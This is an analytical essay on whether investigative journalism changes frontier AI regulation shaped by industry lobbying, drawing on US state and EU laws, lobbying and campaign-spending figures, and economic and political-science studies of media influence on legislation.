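# Can Investigative Journalism Check Industry Lobbying on Frontier AI Regulation?

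## What it would mean for the press to check AI lobbying

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write laws for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the companies that build those models spend heavily to influence what the laws require. Much of that effort is on the public record, but parts of it came to light only because reporters investigated. An accurate, embarrassing story can still leave the law exactly as the lobbyists wanted it. The question is whether exposure, meaning the publication of lobbying, funding or a conflict of interest that the public did not know about, changes the resulting rules.

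Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and work through research problems. Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable", so lawmakers usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Illinois sets it at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden. California uses the same threshold, and New York adds a second condition, a computing cost above $100 million. All three states also single out large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

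### The laws in dispute

The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025). In June 2026, Parliament voted to ease compliance while keeping the main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press notice, 2026). In the United States, California went first with SB 53, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. All three laws impose transparency, safety and incident-reporting duties on large developers, but only Illinois also requires a yearly independent third-party audit. Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of December 2026.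 Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft) would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None would preempt (override) stronger state laws.

### Who lobbies, and with how much

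Lobbying is any attempt by an interested party to influence officials' decisions. Direct lobbying goes to the officials themselves, in a meeting, a briefing paper or a suggested amendment. Outside lobbying reaches them through the public, by advertising, campaign groups, paid advocates or election spending. Build American AI, a nonprofit, does outside lobbying. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), it was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, and the law does not require it to name its donors. A front group presents itself as independent although an industry created it or pays for it without making that role plain. Build American AI is publicly known to be an offshoot of an openly pro-AI political committee, so whether it is a front group depends on whether people who see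 its advertisements can tell who is behind them.

The fullest count of direct lobbyists comes from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched federal disclosure forms for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, worked on at least one of those subjects in 2025. The number had risen 168 percent since 2022, when the share was 11 percent. Since several clients often hire the same lobbyist, they also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. These pairings rose 265 percent over the same three years, to 6,110, and corporations or their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of them.

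In these figures, a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Most of the activity came from clients outside the technology sector, such as Walmart and the American Hospital Association. A phrase search also misses some lobbyists, including those who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres. The 26 percent is a fair measure of how widely AI has spread as a lobbying topic in Washington, but the number of people who lobby on frontier safety law is presumably much smaller.

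Leading AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending on lobbying. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined federal lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 23 percent from the previous quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, more than any other big technology company. Both figures cover all of the companies' federal lobbying, only some of which concerned frontier safety rules. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every two members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental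 Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' 2025 revenue from AI-related work at almost $130 million, a record.

Political donations come to more than that. AI developers and a small number of executives and investors gave over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to industry-affiliated super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The rest went to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. Of the money they raised, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

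### An industry on both sides

The donors behind that $180 million disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, as Stan notes, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, a network launched some months later to counter Leading the Future, supports tighter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections. Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action therefore overstated the case when he told the Project On Government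 Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The pro-regulation money does not necessarily serve the public. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead, and an industry can achieve this by writing rules as well as by blocking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other campaign groups were concerned about this when they wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards.

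A month later, Politico obtained a confidential draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models, and the department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have preempted some state laws, including California's SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it read like the company's business interests "winning out" over its safety concerns.

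That is a claim about motive, which the text of a bill cannot prove. A company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that suits it. The text does support the complaint that the draft was weak. Its figures of 50 people and $1 billion are close to those that California and Illinois use to define catastrophic risk, but those states require developers to plan for and report on risks of that size. Anthropic's draft allowed a model to be stopped only if harm of that size was imminent.

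The opposite suspicion is that a large company may welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. This is much less plausible for the state laws, whose $500 million revenue threshold exempts small firms from the heaviest duties. Either way, exposing "AI lobbying" does not consistently push regulation in one direction. A story that defeats one company's proposal may please its competitor, and a rule that changes after a story has not necessarily improved.

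### Reporting, leaks and campaign research

Investigative journalism is original reporting that reveals facts of public importance that someone has hidden or nobody has assembled. Unassembled facts matter here because much of what the public does not know about lobbying is in filings that nobody has compared. Sledge, for instance, used publicly available election-spending records and independent race ratings to find out how much AI money was going to contested seats.

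Routine news differs from investigative reporting because it doesn't uncover anything. For example, federal law requires Meta to disclose its lobbying total each quarter. A reporter who publishes that figure the morning after its disclosure does readers a service, but the information was already public.

Leaks are harder to classify. Someone has to give a newsroom a document like Anthropic's draft, and that person may be a rival's lobbyist or a congressional aide who wants to stop the bill. If the reporter only publishes the document, the newspaper has helped one interested party against another. The work becomes investigative when the reporter confirms that the document is genuine, compares it with existing law, finds out who wrote it and who has seen it, and asks what the source stands to gain. Readers seldom see how much of this work was done, so they can easily give a newsroom too much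 or too little credit for a leak.

Campaign groups produce research that can look just like journalism, and reporters rely on it, but the groups have already decided what they want. Public Citizen's count of lobbyists uses a careful method, but in the same document Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". A count of lobbyists cannot show that, because Congress fails to pass bills for many other reasons. Some organisations do both kinds of work. The Project On Government Oversight is a watchdog that campaigns for reform, and its lobbying figures come from a news division with its own editorial independence policy. An assessment of what the press can do should classify work by what it consisted of, regardless of who paid for it. When a campaign group finds the facts and a newspaper repeats them, the group deserves most of the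 credit for any result.

### Four levels of outcome

Whether the press has "checked" lobbying can be judged at four levels: the lobbyist's conduct, the text of a rule, its enforcement, and whether the change lasts. A hypothetical case shows how much these levels differ. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that requires independent audits of frontier models. A developer called Northmoor secretly pays a parents' association to campaign against the audits, while its lobbyist gives a friendly senator an amendment that would let companies audit themselves. A newspaper then reveals the payments and where the amendment came from.

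- **Conduct.** Northmoor stops paying the association and parts with the lobbyist.
- **Text.** The committee throws out the amendment, and the bill becomes law with independent audits in it.
- **Enforcement.** Two years later the newspaper reports that Northmoor's "independent" auditor belongs to one of its investors. The attorney general, who had let the arrangement pass, takes the company to court and wins a penalty.
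- **Durability.** Five years on, with the scandal long forgotten, the industry asks the legislature to repeal the audits and Congress to preempt them. Both attempts fail.

A change at one level doesn't necessarily lead to a change at the next. Northmoor could drop its lobbyist and the amendment could still pass. The legislature could require independent audits that no one has the money or will to enforce.

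A resignation or an apology does not by itself change a rule. A person leaves or a company is embarrassed, but the clause that person secured stays in the bill. The company still has an interest in the clause and a budget to defend it, and it can replace the person within a week. A resignation may deter the next attempt or prompt a hearing at which legislators reconsider the text, but the hearing and any new text would each need separate evidence. Journalists and their admirers tend to look no further than the resignation, perhaps because it comes quickly and involves a named person.

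For AI, the last two levels are mostly still in the future. Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028 at the earliest, and that under SB 315 only the state's attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's law also takes full effect in 2028. Most of what anyone can observe in 2026 therefore concerns conduct and text.

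The leak of Anthropic's draft shows how easily the two can be confused. After the criticism, the head of the company's federal affairs team, Anthony Cimino, said it would update the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds, Lau and colleagues report. That was a change of conduct, or a promise of one, and it concerned a document with no legal force. By early December the three main federal proposals all left stronger state laws alone, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". The timing alone doesn't show that the leak caused this shift. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate to spare strong state laws a month before the leak, citing that summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers as the reason to act. Crediting Politico's story with the outcome would require evidence from inside the drafting, such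 as a sponsor who had meant to preempt the states and dropped the clause after reading the story.

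## Theories of why exposure changes a rule or fails to

Revealing a leaked memo or a secret payment changes a rule only if someone with power over the text has a reason to act on it. Most theories of how that happens start by explaining why industry tends to win when the public isn't paying attention. A safety rule for frontier AI spreads its benefits thinly over millions of people and puts its costs on a handful of developers. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Members of the large group get the benefit whether or not they help to win it, so most leave the work to others. In 1971, the economist George Stigler predicted that narrow private interests would dominate regulation.

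Stigler's prediction holds only if most voters are uninformed, and Anthony Downs had explained in 1957 why they would be. A voter who spends a weekend reading about audit requirements has almost no chance of changing an election result, so the voter has little policy reason to do the reading. Economists call the choice to stay uninformed rational ignorance. Voters can make that choice and still care a great deal about AI safety. To change a rule, exposure must therefore either overcome this ignorance or work without voters.

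### News as a by-product of entertainment

Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2008), in *Media versus Special Interests*, argue that news organisations can reduce rational ignorance simply by trying to make money. They identify two obstacles to becoming informed. The first is Olson's problem again: somebody has to collect and check the facts, but no individual wants to pay for work that benefits everyone. A newsroom solves this by doing the work once for all its customers. The second is that each reader has to spend time taking the facts in, which may be more effort than an informed vote is worth to them. But if the story is enjoyable, people read it for pleasure and learn about the regulation as well. Once enough voters know what their representatives are doing, favouring a special interest becomes riskier.

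Dyck and colleagues give the example of Bill Clinton's heart surgery in 2004. People followed the story because he was famous, and appointments at a chain of heart-screening centres in Chicago rose sharply right after it. This is good evidence that people learn from news they read for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people benefit directly from a heart scan but gain little individually from casting a better-informed vote.

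Their political example is more relevant. In July 2005 the Senate's Republican leader announced a vote on permanently repealing the estate tax. Hurricane Katrina then filled the news with poor people stranded in New Orleans, the number of *New York Times* articles about poverty rose two and a half times, and the repeal disappeared from the agenda. It came back the following June. Even if the coverage caused the delay (a crowded Senate calendar might also have), the delay lasted only about nine months.

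Readers also need some reason to expect coverage that takes their side, and in the theory that reason is the publisher's interest in selling papers. Suppose readers are lined up by income from 0 (poorest) to 1 (richest), each prefers news written from the standpoint of someone like themselves, and poorer readers are quicker to stop buying when the price or slant doesn't suit them. A publisher who wants the most sales then picks the point where the readers on either side have equal total sensitivity to price and slant. If the poorer half accounts for 60 percent of all the sensitivity, spread evenly within each half, that point is about 0.42, slightly to the poorer side of the middle. The publisher leans towards consumers and away from producers because consumers are quicker to stop buying.

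The lean depends on poorer readers being in the market. When illiteracy or cost shuts them out, the best position moves towards the rich. A policy newsletter that only lobbyists and law firms can afford presumably has little commercial reason to take the public's side, although its reporters may do so anyway.

The theory also implies that industry will do better on subjects that interest few readers. Dyck and colleagues contrast pension regulation, which hardly anyone wants to read about, with the safety of drinking water, which became the subject of a Hollywood film. The computing threshold in an AI law is more like pension regulation. Many more people would read about a company secretly paying a parents' association to oppose safety audits, and a reporter can use that story to get them to read about the audits too.

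### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. In policymaking that gets little public attention, which Culpepper calls "quiet politics", organised managers usually get the rules they want because they have the capacity to lobby and legislators defer to their expertise. He considers these advantages more important than campaign donations. That may not fully apply in the United States, where AI donors give so much, but it is a good reason to look beyond donations. For example, a senator who has never thought about model audits may accept a developer's wording because nobody else has proposed any.

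Salience, the weight the public gives an issue regardless of which side it takes, weakens these tools. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The review *Quiet politics* (2011) illustrates the steps with Enron, the energy company whose collapse drew attention to conflicts of interest among accounting firms. Voters suddenly cared about a boring subject, and politicians saw something to gain from it. Business journalists found it worth learning the technical details, and the accountants' quiet influence no longer decided the outcome.

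Public attention is limited, so this can happen on only a few issues at a time. Attention also doesn't always hurt business. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) notes that journalists value businesspeople as expert sources, which gives companies some influence over how the press presents a conflict. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, a united business lobby persuaded much of the press to treat it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms, which helped turn public opinion against the tax.

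Divided industries are more vulnerable. In Britain after the financial crisis, once large banks saw that tough structural reform was coming, each concentrated on protecting itself. The AI industry is already funding both sides of the regulatory argument, so exposure may be more damaging to it than to the Swiss employers. Culpepper worries more that audiences no longer see the same news. If half the public never hears of a scandal, the story may not produce enough pressure to matter.

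### A legislator's arithmetic

A small calculation shows how these ideas fit together. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. Take the state senator whom Northmoor, the fictional developer, asked to sponsor an amendment letting companies audit themselves. Northmoor's support is worth L votes to her at the next election. If she sponsors the amendment, there is a probability p that the story gets prominent coverage. If it does, a share r of the N voters in her district will abandon her. Assuming that she cares only about votes, she sides with Northmoor when

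L > p × r × N

If L is 3,000 and N is 300,000, the tipping point is p × r = 0.01. While the subject is obscure, p might be 0.1 and r 0.02, so she expects to lose 600 votes and sponsors the amendment. If a reporter has found the secret payments and the public has started to worry about AI, p might be 0.8 and r 0.03. The expected loss is then 7,200 votes, and she drops the amendment.

Most of the difference comes from the chance of coverage. If p rises to 0.8 and r stays at 0.02, she expects to lose 4,800 votes. If r rises to 0.03 and p stays at 0.1, she expects to lose only 900, which is not enough to change her mind. With these numbers, a reporter who makes the senator expect a front-page story does more to change her mind than a campaign that makes voters somewhat angrier about stories they will probably never see.

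The calculation leaves out Northmoor's response, which could be to offer more support, raising L, or to advertise to voters, lowering r. It also leaves out that voters may have forgotten the story by election day, and that the senator may believe in the amendment, want a job at Northmoor later, or see a chance to make her name by attacking it. If she won her seat by 60,000 votes, she can lose 7,200 and still win. An r of 0.02 is probably too high, since few people choose a state senator because of one clause in one bill. The formula also doesn't apply to unelected officials, who write much of the detail that decides how strict a law is.

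### Coverage that leaves voters no wiser

The arithmetic also depends on prominent coverage informing people. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. In his model, a voter wants to know which of two policies fits the facts, and a journalist has the facts. Interest groups on each side can pay to produce a claim that the voter can't distinguish from a fact. The voter also knows that some journalists are secretly partisan and write one-sided stories.

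If an honest journalist reports that the evidence all points one way, she looks partisan, and readers will trust her less next time. Quoting both sides makes her look fair, so an interest group with the facts against it can benefit by supplying a claim for her to quote. For a wide range of assumptions, the voter then learns nothing from a fully informed journalist. The distortion is worse when the evidence is more likely to be clear, because clear evidence gives the losing side the most reason to manufacture a counterclaim.

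Shapiro developed his model with climate change in mind. A leaked 1998 plan written by a representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists for media work, and to measure success partly by the percentage of articles that questioned climate science. According to a count Shapiro cites, 69 percent of American television news broadcasts on human-caused climate change from 1995 to 2004 gave the competing views roughly equal attention. He calls his evidence only suggestive and admits that the basic model goes too far, since the public did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer. The model cannot represent beliefs that change slowly over years.

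His remedy is to let journalists disclose their politics, because he thinks readers would believe a known Republican who reported without qualification that climate change is real. Many newsrooms' ethics codes discourage or forbid such disclosure.

The model applies better to some AI stories than to others. When the question is whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, a company can produce its own expert, and most readers can't judge which expert is right. A bank record can more easily settle whether the company paid a parents' association. Even then, the company can move the argument back to the merits of the rule. Readers may be sure that Northmoor hid something and still not know whether independent audits are worthwhile.

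Petrova (2010), in *Mass Media and Special Interest Groups*, considers a more direct obstacle, that interest groups can pay for slant. A news outlet in her model earns money from each reader, through sales and advertising, and may also take payments from groups that want their version of events published. These payments include subsidies, bribes and advertising that, by unspoken understanding, will stop if coverage turns hostile. Slant drives some readers away, so the outlet accepts it only if the payment covers the loss. If an outlet makes $20 a year from each reader and a slanted series would lose it 50,000 readers, the interest group would have to pay at least $1 million. If the outlet's income per reader doubled, the minimum payment would double too.

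Petrova finds that richer media are more independent if readers dislike bias and the interest group has a limited budget. But a higher income per reader also lets an outlet cut its price and reach more people. If readers tolerate bias and the group cares about audience size, the larger audience makes slant worth more to the group, and bias increases. The two effects cancel when everyone already buys a paper and competition forces outlets to pass any gain on to their customers.

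She gives examples of the unspoken understanding. After the magazine *Mother Jones* published an article in 1979 on how addictive smoking is, Philip Morris, Brown and Williamson and other tobacco companies cancelled their long-term advertising contracts, and many liquor companies followed. In 2005 General Motors withdrew its advertising from the *Los Angeles Times* after a critical article. Both publications ran their stories, so the advertisers punished coverage rather than suppressed it. The extent of suppression is hard to measure because, when it succeeds, there is no article to count. Dyck and colleagues accept the general point and expect the press to be less inquisitive where a few advertisers supply most of the revenue or where owners have other businesses to protect.

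### Reforms prepared before publication

Research that began around 1980 found that the public often had little to do with how investigative reporting changed policy. The theories above all assume that exposure works through public reaction, and reporters tend to think of their work that way too. They expect that when they reveal a wrong, readers will get angry and officials will give in.

The researchers persuaded journalists to tell them about upcoming investigations so that they could interview people before and after publication. *Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) examined how a single media report affected members of the public, interest group leaders and policymakers. The public and government policymakers changed their views on how important the issue was after the report. Policy also changed, but the researchers concluded that the shift in opinion was not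 the cause. Journalists and government staff had worked on the policy change together. A later experiment in the series found that a Chicago television station's five-part investigation of police brutality, which had taken six months to prepare, significantly affected the views of people who saw the reports or heard about them.

*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992) presents six case studies, each following an investigation from the first idea to its consequences. Reform sped up in all six, and in five the underlying problem became a priority for policymakers. The results were no larger where the public reacted more strongly, which suggests that public anger was not responsible. In most of the cases, officials announced reform proposals before the investigation had been published in full. Reporters had often discussed the problem and possible remedies with them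 in advance, an arrangement the book calls "coalition journalism". Officials seemed to treat the stories as a chance to show leadership and appear to be part of the solution.

The book sorts the consequences into three kinds: deliberation, such as hearings; action against individuals, such as dismissals and prosecutions; and changes to laws, regulations or administration. Only the last changes the text of a rule or how officials apply it. Protess and colleagues thought a story was likely to have consequences if policymakers recognised the problem as real, had a remedy available and worked in a favourable political climate.

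This is important evidence because the interviews took place before anyone knew what effect the stories would have. But there are only six cases, and all of them produced some result, so they are weak evidence about the investigations that officials ignore. They also don't show that the public is irrelevant. A senator who hears from a reporter on Monday that a story will run on Friday knows that p has gone from 0.1 to nearly 1. She may announce a reform on Wednesday because she fears the voters, and a poll the following week would show that their views had hardly changed. To separate fear of voters from real cooperation, a researcher would need cases in which officials acted on a reporter's findings without expecting anyone to read them.

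Either way, this route seems promising for frontier AI because it doesn't require millions of people to care about audit clauses. But it depends on an official who already wants the reform, and a newspaper reporter who helps plan a remedy can hardly judge it impartially later.

### Useful advice and bad rules

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) gives reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that less industry influence means better law. It argues that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already share their clients' aims, rather than buying votes or changing minds. They give these legislators policy information, political intelligence and labour, so that the legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do. An overworked state senator with two assistants may need such help to write a workable AI bill, and much of the technical knowledge is inside the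 companies. If exposure makes her afraid to talk to them, the bill may get worse.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig accepts this description but objects to the result. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues but find help only for those that people with money also support, so they gradually spend more of their time on those issues. The public gets a different agenda from the one it voted for, even though nobody takes a bribe. This influence is very hard to expose because there is no guilty transaction to find, and a reporter would have to show what the legislator would have worked on otherwise.

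Dyck and colleagues do not claim that media pressure produces the best policy, and say it may overshoot towards populism. A legislature responding to public anger might pass an AI rule that punishes the company in the headlines without addressing the risk.

The usual reply is that exposure discourages companies from hiding their lobbying but doesn't stop them from giving advice. Northmoor can still send engineers to a hearing to argue for self-auditing under its own name. It can no longer make the same argument through parents who don't mention who is paying them. I think this reply is right about front groups and hidden authorship, where the secrecy is what misleads people. It is less convincing about what happens after a story draws attention to the issue. People become angry about more than the secrecy, and a legislator may reject a sensible technical correction simply because Northmoor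 proposed it.

### What to look for in the evidence

The theories disagree enough for real cases to tell them apart. Five predictions seem worth testing.

1. Exposure should have more effect on an issue that was obscure beforehand, provided people notice the story. Where the press already covers a subject daily, one more article hardly changes what a legislator expects. Equally large effects on famous controversies would count against Culpepper.
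2. Stories that prove a hidden payment or a hidden author should change the text of rules more often than stories about how dangerous a technology is, because companies can answer the second kind with experts of their own.
3. If officials act out of fear of voters, those in competitive seats should respond most. If Protess and colleagues are right about cooperation, the safety of the seat should matter much less, and there should be drafts or meetings with reporters that date from before publication.
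4. Newsrooms that depend on an AI company for a large part of their income should investigate it less than similar newsrooms that don't.
5. Gains should wear away as coverage declines, beginning with technical guidance and enforcement, which few people follow. If a rule stays strong for years after the press has lost interest, something else is protecting it, such as a determined regulator or a rival industry that benefits.

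## Statistical studies of press coverage, votes and corporate conduct

These predictions are hard to test because newspapers tend to investigate subjects that people already care about. If a legislature tightens a rule after a series of articles, the articles may have caused the change, or growing public concern may have caused both. Economists try to separate these explanations by comparing places or days that received different amounts of political coverage by chance, for example because of where a magazine sold, where a district boundary ran, or whether a hurricane struck on the day of a vote.

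### Muckraking magazines and Congress

In a 2013 journal article, Dyck and colleagues studied the "muckrakers", American magazine journalists who exposed corporate and political wrongdoing in the early 1900s. There was no national radio or television, so people who didn't read the magazines saw much less of the reporting. Dyck and colleagues asked whether members of Congress voted differently on regulation when muckrakers had written about the subject and many of their constituents read the magazines.

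The researchers examined 40 final votes on domestic regulation in the House of Representatives between 1902 and 1917. Muckrakers had covered the subject of 23 of these. The researchers also worked out how many copies *McClure's*, a leading muckraking magazine, sold in each district. Sales averaged 1,332 copies and ranged from 90 to more than 11,000. To avoid deciding which side of each bill served the public, they scored each member's vote by the average ideology of the members who voted the same way, on a scale from about -1 on the left to 1 on the right.

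Each member serves as his own baseline, so a reliably progressive member from a progressive district doesn't count as evidence. Each bill has a baseline too, in case the whole House moved left on it. After both adjustments, members from districts that read a lot of *McClure's* moved slightly further left than their colleagues on the muckrakers' subjects in particular. The paper puts the shift at 79 percent of a member's average score, but that percentage is large only because the average score is close to zero. With the strictest controls, about 1,200 extra copies in a district (one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread) moved the score by 0.03. On a typical bill with two evenly matched sides, that would equal roughly four in every hundred members changing their vote, which could change the outcome if the vote was close.

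Readers' existing views, rather than the magazine, may explain the votes. People who hated railroad monopolies could have bought *McClure's* for its railroad stories and also elected members who would vote against the railroads. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines can't rule this out. The circulation figures also date from 1917, after the votes. The list of muckraking articles came from a 1961 anthology and its bibliography, which may over-represent articles that people remembered because reforms followed.

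Of the studies here, the one that comes closest to measuring the effect of exposing lobbying looks at "The Treason of the Senate", a series *Cosmopolitan* ran in 1906. The series accused senators of serving business interests and named 21 of them. Those senators voted further to the left afterwards, while senators in general moved to the right. However, named senators from states where *Cosmopolitan* sold well moved no further than the other named senators. State legislatures still chose senators at the time, so embarrassment in front of colleagues may have mattered more than readers' anger.

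The series also strengthened the case for letting voters elect senators directly. The Senate rejected a constitutional amendment to that effect in 1902 but passed one in 1911. *Cosmopolitan*'s sales don't predict how senators voted in 1902, but they predict which seats later switched from no to yes. A state with sales one standard deviation higher was 14 percentage points more likely to switch. The result held after controlling for sales of *McClure's*, which was popular in the same states but had not run the series.

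This is fairly good evidence that exposure helped to change the text of a rule, and the Seventeenth Amendment has lasted for more than a century. However, opinion was moving quickly, and by 1911, 20 states had adopted their own versions of direct election. Dyck and colleagues allow for that, but their *Cosmopolitan* figures are from 1915, and the growing popularity of reform in some states may have increased the magazine's sales there.

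### Representatives whom the local paper ignores

Series like that one are rare, and most of the attention a legislator gets is routine. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2008; journal version 2010), Snyder and Strömberg asked what representatives do differently when the local press hardly covers them. They noticed that newspaper markets often don't match congressional districts. In Missouri, 93 percent of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived in the state's northwestern district, so the paper had good reason to follow that district's representative. People in the south of the district read the *Kansas City Star*, which had only 18 percent of its readers in the district.

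They call the fit "congruence". For each newspaper that people in an area read, they multiply its share of local sales by the share of its readers who live in the district, then add up the results. If a paper with 60 percent of local sales has 90 percent of its readers in the district, and a paper with the other 40 percent has 10 percent of its readers there, congruence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. It would be 1 if everyone read papers that sold only within the district.

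Going from 0 to 1 adds about 50 articles a year about the representative in a typical newspaper, which otherwise prints about 100. The chance that a voter can name a House candidate rises by about 28 percentage points, as much as the difference between voters who left education after grade school and those with some college. Representatives testify at 46 percent more congressional hearings, often to ask for money for their districts. The gap between how Democrats and Republicans vote is 25 percent smaller, and federal spending per person is about 10 percent higher.

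These numbers are for an extreme change in congruence. The standard deviation across districts is only 0.24, and a difference of that size would mean roughly one more hearing appearance every six years.

The evidence on voters is stronger than the evidence on representatives. People in congruent areas knew no more than others about their senators, whose coverage doesn't depend on district boundaries, which suggests that these areas didn't just have residents who were better informed in general. Snyder and Strömberg also followed counties that redistricting moved to a new district. The effect on voters' knowledge persisted, but the effect on spending fell to between 3 and 5 percent and was barely distinguishable from chance. They acknowledge that their method is weaker for representatives' behaviour, because a redrawn district is no longer quite the same district.

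It is also unclear whether the extra effort benefits the country. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat whom the local press covered closely, testified at hearings 14 times in 1994, often for public works in his district. He lost his seat that year, partly because he had supported a crime bill that banned assault weapons. Coverage seems to make representatives more responsive to their own constituents. The benefits of a frontier AI rule would reach far beyond any one district, but a developer's offices or data centres may be concentrated in a few. Close local newspaper coverage in one of those districts might make its representative more protective of the company.

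State legislators have written most American frontier AI law so far. Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics* notes that voters know very little about them. Extra coverage could therefore make more difference in state capitals than in Congress, if voters read it.

### Votes on distracted days

On June 17, 2015, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The next day, the House voted on a bill to repeal a tax on medical devices. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) uses days like this to test whether members side more with donors when the public is distracted. The study covers 666 votes on the final passage of bills from 2005 to 2018, including 63 on days when a natural disaster, major accident, terrorist attack or mass shooting was the main event crowding out political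 news. It excludes bills related to the event, such as an immigration bill after a terrorist attack.

They used residents' political donations to estimate what each district wanted. They assumed, for example, that a donor who worked in renewable energy shared that industry's position on an energy bill. If more than 62.5 percent of a district's donors with a stake in a bill were on one side, that side counted as the district's position. Members voted with their districts 74 percent of the time.

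On ordinary days, about $11,000 more from interest groups that opposed the district's position was associated with an 8.3-percentage-point drop in the chance that a member voted with the district. On the most distracted days, the drop was 20.8 points. When Balles and colleagues randomly assigned the distracted days 1,000 times, they never got a difference that large. Money from groups that agreed with the district had no additional effect on distracted days, which makes sense because a member who pleases both donors and voters has nothing to hide.

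The difference of 12.5 points is probably too high because a few very large donations strongly influence it. When the researchers capped those donations, the additional drop for a typical difference in money shrank to 4.5 points, on top of an ordinary-day drop of 13.6. The distraction still matters, but it increases the ordinary-day drop by about a third rather than more than doubling it.

The ordinary-day figures can't show that money changes votes, since groups give to members who already agree with them, and Balles and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Party explains much of the relationship. For each $10,000, the drop is 7.4 points across all members, but only 1.9 points among Democrats and 3.4 among Republicans when the parties are analysed separately. The change on distracted days is better evidence, because a hurricane doesn't alter who has already donated to whom, but it is clear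 only among Democrats. Among Republicans it could easily be chance, although the data can't establish that the parties really differ.

Another weakness is that the study uses donors to represent a whole district, and donors are richer than most voters. The researchers found that their measure matched California ballot results and national surveys well.

The study also offers an early test of whether legislators in competitive seats respond most to the risk of exposure. In seats where the last margin was under 5 percent, opposing money had a somewhat weaker link to votes on ordinary days. A close race makes both votes and donations more valuable, so the link could have been either weaker or stronger. The additional effect of distraction was no larger in these seats, and it was not noticeably smaller among members about to retire, who did not face re-election. There were few votes in either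 group, so this is only modest evidence against fear of voters as the explanation.

Party leaders may contribute to the effect of distraction by choosing when bills reach the floor. Under divided government, bills on distracted days set donors against constituents for about nine more members of the House majority than bills on other days did. Bills that leaders sent to the floor on distracted days were also 15 percentage points more likely to reach a final vote the same day. But Balles and colleagues identified only seven bills whose timing looked deliberate, and the effect of distraction was just as large without them.

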